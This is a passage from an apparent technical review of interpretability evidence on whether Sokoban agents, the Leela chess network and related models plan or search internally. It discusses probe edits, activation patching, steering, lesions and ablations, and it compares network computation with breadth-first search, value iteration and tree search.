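| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

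The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, though their results varied widely. In layer 3 their mean success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random vectors must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. This is fairly easy in a level with two routes, since almost any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route leaves it with the long one. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the most convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

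Bush and colleagues also edited the agent towards the correct plan in levels it normally fails, and report that these edits had the expected effect. This is a better test than steering the agent onto a worse route, because merely disrupting the network is unlikely to make it solve such a level.

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to edit plans on the hard Boxoban levels, where they found the simpler edit inadequate. Their edit changes the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that brings the probe's score up to a chosen value $\alpha$. With $p$ for the probe's weights,

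$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

In an invented example, the score for "up" at some square is −40 and $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 25$. Adding $p$ once, as Bush and colleagues did, raises the score to −15, and another direction probably still scores higher. With $\alpha = 30$, the value that worked best for box pushes, the new formula adds 2.8 times $p$ and brings the score to exactly 30. If the score is already above 30, the formula does not change the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other four answers to zero.

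They then measured how often the edit made the agent act accordingly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they repeated the experiment by editing the channels directly instead of using the probe. These are the results as percentages:

| Information edited | Probe, average | Probe, best case | Channels, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 49.3 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Direction of agent's steps | 7.1 | 20.7 | 53.2 |
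| Which box comes next | 5.5 | 15.1 | – |
| Which target comes next | 4.6 | 13.2 | – |

The probe for the next box had an F1 of 74.2%, so that information can be decoded from the network. But rewriting it had almost no effect, which suggests that the network makes little use of it.

A low score for an edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, though. The score for edits to the agent's steps rose from 20.7% to 53.2% when the researchers edited the channels directly instead of using the probe's weights. They explain that the probes had given weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so the probe-based edits partly changed the wrong channels. They add that the channels for the agent's steps matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and that they did not exclude the cases where it was. This is probably also why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's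 path so easily, since their test levels made the agent walk some distance before reaching any boxes.

The gain for box pushes, from 82.5% to 86.3%, is much smaller, and the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The highest scores in the channel experiment, close to 99% and above, came from channels that hold only the agent's immediate next action. Those edits provide very little evidence about planning, because any network that chooses a move must represent it somewhere just before the output.

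### Why the average and the best case differ

A box about to move right could instead move up, down or left. To calculate the average success rate, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternatives at each of 8,000 points and counted the 24,000 edits separately. For the best-case rate, they counted a point as a success if any of its three edits worked without causing a simple deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall.

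The researchers introduced the second measure because the agent seemed to resist edits to its planned moves that would make the level unsolvable. For instance, it would not push a box against a wall if a later part of its plan needed the box away from that wall. An agent that rejects a bad edit might be evaluating it, so this resistance would be evidence of more than a stored route.

But the best-case figures don't support this explanation by themselves, because three attempts will succeed more often than one for any reason at all. If each edit worked independently with probability 0.493, at least one of the three would work with probability

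$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 0.87,$$

which is slightly above the 82.5% that the researchers observed. The same calculation gives 19.8%, 15.6% and 13.2% for the other three probes, against observed values of 20.7%, 15.1% and 13.2%. The best case looks like little more than the average with three tries. To test the explanation, the researchers could sort the 24,000 edits by whether a solver such as A\* finds the level still solvable after the edited push, and compare the success rates of the two groups.

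### Edits that create impossible states

Another possible reason for the resistance is that the edit makes the plan in memory inconsistent. For example, the agent might plan to push a box four squares right and then up onto a target. Its memory marks "right" on four squares and "up" on the next. An edit that writes "down" on the box's current square leaves the other marks in place, so the first move now takes the box off the route they describe. No real level would have produced this state, so training gave the network no reason to handle it sensibly.

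Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments, because they edited only the current square of the box, target or agent. The contradictory information elsewhere may have made the network malfunction or restored the old plan, which would explain why the agent usually returned to a better route once the edits stopped. A more obvious problem was that the agent began to act at random when the edit strength $\alpha$ was too high, so the researchers had to search for a value that worked without breaking the network.

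An edit to part of the network's memory can contradict the rest, which makes both success and failure harder to interpret. An edit can fail because the network doesn't use the edited information, because the unedited memory has more influence on the output, or because the edit has disrupted the network's computation. It can also appear to succeed because the disrupted network happens to behave as intended, which may be what happened with the random vectors on the agent's path. Random vectors of the same size as the edit help check for this, but they don't create the same contradictions as a meaningful edit. Writing a complete alternative route into memory would avoid most of the contradictions.

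The two experiments also differ in where they changed the network's plan, and this difference matters more for planning. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the entry for the push about to happen, so success shows that the entry at the box's square controls the next push. A network using the table-of-directions heuristic would pass that test. Bush and colleagues also made changes at squares further along the route. When marks on squares the agent has not yet reached make it turn away from a route, the later part of the plan must be influencing the earlier moves.

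Neither experiment shows that the agent compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the probe first reads a route down and to the right for the fourth box, then a different route, which the agent follows. They found no sign that the network holds several plans at once.

### Patching the chess network

Jenner and colleagues could not use a probe to write a new plan into Leela in the same way, so they used activation patching on one square and one layer at a time.

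In the example puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 leads to checkmate by the rook on h4. In the early layers, the most important square is h6, where the researchers altered the board. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land.

The pattern held on average over all 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. Taking the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle raises the comparison figure, so the gap is strong evidence that Leela uses information stored at the future square.

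The landing square of the opponent's reply was not important in the same way, and the researchers don't know why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

Information at h4 must reach g6 to affect the choice of the first move. Attention heads carry information between squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time. The twelfth head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each of which sets how much information moves from one square to another. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

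When the researchers set that single entry to zero, the correct move lost over 1.5 in log odds in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A loss of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing all the other 4,095 entries in the head at once had a much smaller effect. The entry is therefore important in a substantial minority of puzzles. In the rest, up to nine in ten, Leela either had other ways to move the information or depended on it less.

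Leela also has heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked everything they carried out of its landing square, except the link back to the square the piece came from. They used only puzzles in which the line continues after the third move, so that there were later moves to compute. In 60% of these, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or cutting the link from a random square, had little effect.

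This part of the evidence comes closest to showing evaluation, since the network seems to compute what a piece would do from a square it has not reached. A simple pattern could more easily explain the importance of h4 alone. A stored pattern could still include the squares the rook attacks from h4, but it would have to cover them for many different pieces and positions.

### Longer lines and alternative ones

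Diogo Cruz extended these experiments to longer puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Probes could also read the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, with accuracy that was low but higher than on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can represent.

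The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a type 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, as in a sacrifice, and the third lands elsewhere. L12H12 was the most important head for type 112 but mattered less in the other types. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in those that don't.

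This variety makes it unlikely that Leela uses one general procedure for looking ahead. But L12H12 seems to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or at moves three to five, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism instead of learning a separate pattern for each depth. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

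His last experiment bears more directly on search. He found 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves, which began lines A and B. Damaging the information at the landing square of line B's first move made Leela favour line A, and vice versa. Damaging the information at the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect on Leela's choice of first move.

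The first of these effects is nearly automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so when B's probability falls, the combined probability of the other moves must rise. The effect of the third move is more informative, because it indicates that the network's support for B depends on what happens later in that line, and that the network holds information about both lines at once. A network that compared lines would behave this way, but so would one with two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own first move, and an output layer that simply takes the stronger. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search, the difference between these two networks depends on whether the strength of each detector reflects a predicted outcome.

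### Solved in the middle, wrong at the end

All of these chess experiments used puzzles that Leela gets right. Sandmann and colleagues looked for puzzles that Leela solves at an earlier layer but gets wrong in its final output. They used the logit lens, a method that shows what the network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. The method switches off everything that later layers would add and passes the resulting activations to the output head.

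Leela's play generally improves in later layers. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped after layer 10 had a rating of 1,082, and the full network had 2,268. But on many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer and then fell behind another move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. They also required that Leela find the rest of the winning line after being given the first move, which rules out positions it doesn't understand.

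The winning line includes a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move is usually a check or a capture. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

A middle layer might have found these moves without looking ahead. The middle layers tend to like captures and checks, and a player with that taste would sometimes land on a winning sacrifice by accident. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and the results were similar:

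- Patching the landing square of the third move had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers.
- Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 cost the winning move over 1.5 in log odds in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles.

The causal effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. The researchers attributed this to the correct move starting with a lower probability, so an intervention had less probability to remove. Probe accuracy was also lower, which may be partly because the puzzles were harder, since probes on random networks also did worse on them.

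Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten answer depends on this mechanism. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still on top in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one attention entry knocked the correct move off the top in 29.9% of them, so in these cases the middle layers were relying on information from the later move. The other 70% are less certain, because other heads may have kept the correct move on top, or it may never have depended on look-ahead.

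### What overrides the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they took four concepts from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, including the safety of one's own king and the threats posed by the opponent. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favours would change the value of each concept on average. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and late layers gave increasing weight to safety.

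They then pushed the activations in the direction that reduces one of these preferences, a technique known as steering. The best setting, applied at layer 13, made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Without further adjustment, the same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

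The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, because random vectors did much worse. It is weaker evidence that steering recovered a solution an earlier layer had found. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive Leela should do better on them either way. The same setting solved 34.4% of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in that set. Having found the solution earlier did make a difference, but the gap between these two figures measures that difference better than the 71.7% does.

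Leela's training might have taught it to play safe in these positions, in which case its final answer would be what it was trained to give. To check, Sandmann and colleagues took the tree search that produces Leela's training targets and ran it on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. More likely, Leela learned a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games but leads to errors in rare ones.

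### What a forgotten puzzle does to the inference

Researchers often move between a network's internals and its behaviour as if one implied the other. With forgotten puzzles in the picture, there are four possibilities for any position:

| | Network plays the winning move | Network plays another move |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead finds the winning line | Solved by look-ahead | Forgotten |
| Look-ahead doesn't find it | Solved by a heuristic or by luck | Ordinary failure |

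Behavioural tests can show whether a network solves a puzzle, but not whether it looks ahead. Its score on diagnostic puzzles therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often it looks ahead, because it can solve some puzzles with heuristics alone, and it can find the solution to others by looking ahead but then forget it.

Probes and patching have the opposite weakness, because they can show that the network looks ahead in a position without showing which move it will play. Someone who fully understood L12H12 but not the last layer would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles. How often this would happen in ordinary positions is unknown. Puzzles overrepresent sacrifices, where the network's late preference for safety hurts its play most.

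Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning in which a plan has to influence the agent's action. The forgotten puzzles also show that this definition is ambiguous. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the L12H12 entry reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead affected the probabilities, but Leela would not have played the winning move either way. Whether that counts as planning depends on whether influencing the action means changing the probabilities or changing the move.

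### Causal criteria for language models

Recent work on language models sets explicit criteria for distinguishing a plan that researchers can read from one that the model uses. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning for a future word only if an internal feature represents the word before the model writes it, and changing that feature also changes earlier words in the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* has a similar condition called backward planning, in which the representation of a future word causes the model to write a context that the word fits. A model that is merely predictable, like the one that counts in twos, would not meet either condition.

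Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten sizes of model from three families on rhyming couplets. In all three families, a probe at the end of the first line could read the rhyme of the second line, and it did so better in larger models. But patching the activations at that point had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the information at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer. The equivalent condition for Sokoban is that editing a late push should change the moves that lead up to it. Bush and colleagues' edits further along a route partly test this. A network could meet all these criteria without searching, by settling on a single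 rhyme or route and working backwards from it.

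## Removing recurrence and other components

Besides editing what a network stores, researchers can remove one of its parts, either before training or afterward (a lesion). The two tests can give different results for the same part. A Sokoban agent trained without memory can learn to recompute its route from the board at every step. An agent trained with memory does not need to learn this, so it may fail when researchers wipe its memory, even though another network could solve the same levels without memory.

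### Training without memory

Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network on unfiltered Sokoban levels and tested them on new ones:

| Network | Distinctive feature | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Grid-shaped memory, repeated ticks | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | No memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No memory | 25% | 92% |
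| Imagination-augmented agent | Simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | Memory without a grid, repeated ticks | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Layers that mirror a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

Recurrence alone is not enough. The flat LSTM has three layers and three ticks, just like the DRC(3,3), but it did worse than both networks without memory. A structure designed for planning isn't enough either, since the last two networks in the table have one and solved the fewest levels. The value iteration network did much better on a simple navigation task that suits its design, solving 80% of the levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC(3,3).

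The DRC solved only slightly more levels than the ResNet, but the ResNet failed four times as often. Unfiltered levels leave little room for a larger gap, since even the memoryless DRC(1,1) used to create the medium set solved about 95% of them. Testing on unfiltered levels therefore can't show what memory adds on hard levels.

The difference between the networks is clearer on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solved more of these levels than their ResNet, by 29 percentage points after 100 million training steps and by 17 points after two billion. Some of the apparent need for memory is therefore a difference in how quickly the networks learn.

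We can also compare the two networks at times when they were equally good on unfiltered levels:

| Unfiltered levels solved | Network and training steps | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | DRC(3,3), 100 million | 47.9% |
| 95.4% | ResNet, 1 billion | 50.0% |
| 97.9% | DRC(3,3), 500 million | 66.6% |
| 97.9% | ResNet, 2 billion | 59.4% |

If the DRC searched while the ResNet used only heuristics, we would expect the DRC to be clearly ahead on levels where shallow heuristics fail. It was two points behind in the first comparison and seven ahead in the second. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that DRCs and ResNets that perform similarly on easier levels perform similarly on harder ones. These results give little support to the idea that memory leads to a different kind of solution. Both networks could still be searching, since a ResNet could search from layer to layer.

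The sizes of the networks are uncertain. Guez and colleagues list 52.6 million parameters for their ResNet and 2.0 million for the DRC(3,3), which would mean the DRC won with a small fraction of the weights. In their replication, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 3.07 million for the ResNet and 1.29 million for the DRC(3,3). The original team told them that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

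### Replacing ticks with layers

Guez and colleagues also compared the DRC(3,3) with a DRC(1,9) and a DRC(9,1). All three apply nine layers of computation before each action, but the DRC(9,1) applies each layer only once.

On unfiltered levels, the DRC(1,9) performed worse than the other two, and the DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but finished close to the DRC(3,3). When the researchers trained these two larger networks directly on medium levels for a billion steps, the DRC(9,1) solved 94% and the DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%, so repeated ticks are not necessary for strong play.

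This comparison doesn't isolate repetition, because it also changes the number of weights. From the parameter counts that Taufeeque and colleagues give for the DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3), each extra layer adds 148,800 parameters, while extra ticks add none. If further layers are the same size, a DRC(*D*,*N*) has

$$838{,}725 + 148{,}800 \times D$$

parameters. That gives 0.99 million for the DRC(1,9), 1.29 million for the DRC(3,3) and 2.18 million for the DRC(9,1). The DRC(9,1) has three times as many recurrent weights as the DRC(3,3), and three times as much memory per square. The DRC(1,9) has only a third as many recurrent weights, so it may have done worse because it was too small.

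Researchers could give a DRC(9,1) about as many recurrent weights as a DRC(3,3) by narrowing its layers from 32 channels to about 18, because the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its number of channels. But nine layers of 18 channels still have about 1.7 times the memory of three layers of 32. No version of this ablation can hold weights, memory and computation constant at once.

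The success of the DRC(9,1) is also weak evidence about whether a network searches. A program can repeat a step nine times by looping or by containing nine copies of it, and training could produce such copies in nine separate layers. The DRC(9,1) also still has a loop, because it carries its memory from one action to the next. Over a 30-move solution, it runs its nine layers 30 times.

Bush and colleagues examined a DRC(9,1), which has no repeated ticks, after 100 million training steps. It solved 94.2% of unseen unfiltered levels. With five thinking steps it solved 5.3% more medium levels, compared with 0.8% more for their DRC(1,9). The DRC(9,1)'s decoded plan also became more accurate as it waited. The benefit of thinking time therefore doesn't depend on repeated ticks.

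In the DRC(9,1), probes read planned box pushes well only in layers 6 to 8. Editing those planned pushes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network stores its box plan in several layers but changes it in only one of them. If so, a lesion in layer 8 might do little damage even though probes can easily read the plan there.

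### A plan without any recurrence

Both groups also looked for plans in a ResNet. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers for 250 million steps. Probes for future box pushes improved up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's steps improved up to about layer 16. Bush and colleagues think the network may first plan how to move the boxes and then plan where the agent has to walk.

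In Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, the best probe on a single layer scored an F1 of 63.9%, compared with 84.5% for a probe that read all the layers. This suggests that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The plan also didn't improve over the course of an episode, which is what we would expect from a network that starts again at every step.

Bush and colleagues could also steer their ResNet by editing its activations. This worked very well in the first layer, even though probes decoded the plan more accurately from later layers. They suggest that the network drafts its plan in the first layer and then refines it. But a convolutional layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the first block can't contain a route worked out across the whole board. Steering would also work if an edit there acted like a change to the board, such as a wall across the short route,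 which the remaining 23 blocks then took into account.

Removing recurrence before training therefore doesn't remove the plan, or at least not the kind of plan that a probe can read, because the remaining layers learn to compute it instead. This compensation limits what any ablation before training can show. Without recurrence, a network that would have used memory to search might instead use extra layers to store more heuristics, and score about the same.

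Guez and colleagues' smaller ablations had mild effects for the same reason. Without the shortcut that gives each layer averages and maxima over the whole grid, the DRC(3,3) learned more slowly but reached the same performance. Without the connection from the top layer back to the bottom one, its performance varied more between runs and ended slightly lower. A simpler memory unit with half as many parameters did almost as well as the ConvLSTM. None of these parts is essential for learning Sokoban, but a network trained with them might still depend heavily on any of them.

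### Wiping the plan from a trained network

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues lesioned a trained DRC(3,3). They had sorted its 96 channels into 59 *path channels*, which mark where boxes and the agent will move, and 37 others, which mostly hold short-lived information, such as the next action, or have no clear meaning.

The researchers didn't hold the channels at zero, which would have produced activations unlike any the network met in training. Instead, they set a channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute it from the previous observation. The channel could then contain only what the network can rebuild in a single step, and nothing it had built up over many steps. They measured the fall in the solve rate:

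| Channels wiped | Number | Fall in solve rate | Fall per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% | 1.12 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 0.28 |

The middle row controls for the number of channels wiped. Wiping 59 channels might do more damage than wiping 37 because it removes more of the network, but wiping channels that held the plan still did about four times as much damage as wiping an equal number of other channels. This is strong evidence that the trained network relies on a plan it carries forward from earlier steps.

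It also shows how much the two kinds of ablation can differ. The network normally solves 76.6% of medium levels, the researchers' default set. The lesioned network solves about 19% if the 57.6% drop is in percentage points, or 32% if it is relative to that rate. The ResNet, which never had a memory, solves 59.4%. A network can therefore solve most medium levels without memory, but this one can't because it learned to depend on its memory.

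The test is less informative about the other 37 channels. Eight of them carry the agent's next action, so removing them would presumably ruin its play. Wiping their old values does little, though, because the network recalculates the next action at every step. The 10.5% measures how much the network relies on old information in these channels, not how important they are.

Wiping the same number of other channels as a control doesn't ensure an equal disturbance to the network. If path channels normally hold larger values, wiping them changes the network's state more. A stricter control would wipe sets of channels whose removal changes the activations by the same amount, or replace the channels' values with values from a different level.

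Like the edits to the plan, the lesion tests whether the network uses its stored route, not whether it found that route by comparing several.

### Damage that isn't about search

Removing a component can lower performance for reasons unrelated to search. Destroying the output layer, for example, would reduce any agent's solve rate to almost nothing, whether or not it searched. To link a component to look-ahead, researchers need to show that removing it hurts look-ahead more than it hurts ordinary play.

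They could do this with the earlier pair of two-box Sokoban levels, where the nearest-box rule loses the original level but solves the control. A lesion could have three kinds of effect:

| What the lesion removes | Original level | Control level |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to look ahead, but not the nearest-box rule | Fails | Solves |
| The ability to follow any plan | Fails | Fails |
| A learned exception for boxes against walls | Fails | Solves |

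The pair can distinguish general damage from specific damage, but not a loss of look-ahead from the loss of one exception. Researchers would need many kinds of trap to tell those apart, because damage to a general look-ahead mechanism should affect most of them, while damage to one exception should affect only the traps that exception covers.

A lesion can also do too little damage. Suppose that a network keeps two copies of its plan, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and acts on the stronger:

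$$\text{signal} = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Removing either copy leaves the signal at 1, and removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one copy at a time would conclude that neither matters. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found a related effect in language models. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer often changed its output in a way that partly compensated for the removal.

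The Sokoban plan seems to have little of this redundancy. Wiping the 37 random path channels, 63% of the total, caused 72% of the damage from wiping all of them. If many channels had been spare copies, wiping some of them should have done much less damage. Leela may have more redundancy, which would explain why zeroing one entry in L12H12 mattered in only a minority of puzzles.

### MuZero with its search removed

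Nobody knows in advance whether these Sokoban and chess networks have any search to remove. The DeepMind agent MuZero is a useful comparison because it certainly searches, using Monte Carlo tree search over a learned model of its environment. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested MuZero with search removed from different parts of the agent.

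The search does three jobs in MuZero. It produces the targets that the agent's policy network learns to copy, it chooses the moves that generate the training data, and it chooses the moves when training is over. The researchers tested combinations of these on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and simulated robot control, with ten training runs per task. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%:

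| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only for training targets | 68.5% |
| Only for choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| In all three jobs | 100% |

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most during learning, both by improving the training targets and by leading the agent to more useful experience. The trained policy network therefore keeps much of the benefit when it runs without search, as Leela's does.

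If removing a suspected search mechanism from a trained network does little harm, the network may not use the mechanism much now, but the mechanism could still have been important earlier in training. Researchers can test for this by removing the mechanism from copies of the network saved at different points in training.

Shallow search trees with simple simulated play did as well as more complex methods except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning two steps ahead was surprisingly strong even in Go. A lesion that removes search beyond the second move could therefore have little effect on an average task, even in an agent that searches much further. The lesion would have to be tested on problems that need the extra depth.

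Hamrick and colleagues also tested how well MuZero generalises by training it on different numbers of mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and testing it on new ones. Planning with a good model could make up for small differences between training and testing, but it didn't produce strong generalisation by itself. This is direct evidence that an agent can search and still fail an extrapolation test. If the learned model or the value estimates are wrong in an unfamiliar maze, searching with them can give a wrong answer.

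### Recursive reasoning models

A recent dispute over small puzzle-solving networks shows why a high score shouldn't be credited to a design's most distinctive feature without an ablation. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, one updating quickly and the other slowly. They compared this design to the brain's use of several timescales. With about 1,000 training examples per task and no pretraining, the model solved many hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes. It also scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

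The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of the model were responsible for its performance. It found that the two-module hierarchy added little compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Most of the gain came from an outer loop, in which the model repeatedly refines its answer and training corrects it after each round. *Less is More*, which introduced the still smaller Tiny Recursive Model, reports that in these tests, correcting every round instead of only one raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the hierarchical recursion raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%.

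The Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy and uses a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, against 55% for the hierarchical model. In its ablations, changing the training method again had a larger effect than changing the architecture. Going back to two separate modules lowered the score to 82.4%, while training through only the last step of the recursion lowered it to 56.5%. Doubling the number of layers also lowered the score, so adding capacity doesn't always help.

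These ablations show which components produced the scores, but not whether the trained networks search. A network that repeatedly refines its answer could be trying and rejecting alternatives, or filling in one forced digit after another by local constraint propagation. Either method would do better with more rounds and worse without the loop.

Studies of individual puzzles are more informative on this point. In 2026 Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu reported that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model can fail a Sudoku with only one blank cell, although it solves much harder ones. They attribute this to the lack of a stable fixed point, which makes the model prone to overthinking. They also found that the model could stay on a wrong answer for many rounds, and they describe its behaviour as guessing rather than reasoning. A search procedure that checked its answer against the rules of Sudoku would reject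 a wrong grid, so these failures suggest that the model lacks a reliable evaluation step, though it might still generate and discard several candidate answers.

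## Matching the network's computation to a known search algorithm

Removing a part of a network shows what the network depends on, but not what that part computes. To find that out, researchers compare the network's activations and weights, step by step, with an algorithm they already understand. They need an exact description of each candidate algorithm, because several algorithms can give the same answer and differ only in what they store along the way.

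### What each algorithm stores

Breadth-first search keeps a list of the positions it has reached and, for each one, the position it came from. In each round, it adds every unreached position that is one move away from those already on the list. When it reaches the goal, it follows the stored links back to the start to recover the route. If every move counts equally, this is a shortest route. The search can also start at the goal and work outwards until it reaches the player.

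Value iteration stores a number for every position, which estimates the reward still to come from there. In each round it updates all the numbers at once:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma\, V_k(s') \,\big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in position $s$, $s'$ is the resulting position, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The quantity in brackets is the action's value, often called its Q-value. Once the values stop changing, the player takes the action with the highest Q-value in each position.

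Tree search, which chess engines use, stores sequences of moves that branch out from the current position. The same position can appear on several branches. The program repeatedly extends a branch, estimates how good its last position is, and passes the estimate back along the branch towards the current position, where it affects the choice of the first move.

A corridor of five cells, A to E, shows what each algorithm predicts about activations. The player starts at A, stepping onto E earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the discount rate is 0.9. All values start at 0.

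| Round | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Value of D | Cells reached by breadth-first search from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | C, D |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | B, C, D |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | A, B, C, D |

Value iteration gives each cell a value in the same round that breadth-first search reaches it, so the timing of the activations can't separate the two algorithms. Probes would also have trouble separating them, because a cell at distance $d$ from the goal has the value $0.9^{d-1}$, so the distance can be calculated from the value and the value from the distance.

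A tree search from A, by contrast, holds 13 positions after four moves, even though the corridor has only five cells, because each step back creates a new branch. Unless it can estimate the value of unfinished branches, it gives no cell a value until one branch reaches E, and then the values along that branch appear together. Activity that spreads outwards from the player would count against value iteration, which always starts from the reward, but it would fit either a tree search or a breadth-first search that starts at the player.

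Breadth-first search and value iteration can choose different routes when some moves carry larger penalties than others. Suppose the player at S can reach the goal G in two moves through a muddy cell M, or in four moves through the clean cells P, Q and R. Entering M carries a penalty of 0.5, and the other moves carry none. Working backwards from G, breadth-first search reaches S through M in round 2 and keeps that route. Value iteration also selects M at first, which gives S a value of $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.4$. In round 4, the clean route gives S a value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the selected first move changes from M to P. A network that runs value iteration should show this change at that point.

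Standard Sokoban has the same penalty for every step, so researchers would need a network trained on terrain where the penalty varies, like the mud and sand maps that Razlighi and colleagues used.

Sokoban raises a further difficulty because each position includes the locations of the player and all the boxes. On an open 8 × 8 area, four boxes and a player can stand in about 38 million arrangements. The DRC(3,3) has 96 channels on a 10 × 10 grid, or 9,600 numbers, so it can't keep a separate value for every arrangement. If the network runs one of these algorithms, it must do so on a simpler problem, such as moving one box across the floor.

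### Value iteration as a network design

In 2016 Aviv Tamar and colleagues built the algorithm into a network called a value iteration network. Part of the network holds a grid of rewards and a grid of values. A convolution combines the two to produce one grid of Q-values for each action, and the highest Q-value across actions at each square becomes that square's next value. Repeating these two steps *k* times carries out *k* rounds of the formula above.

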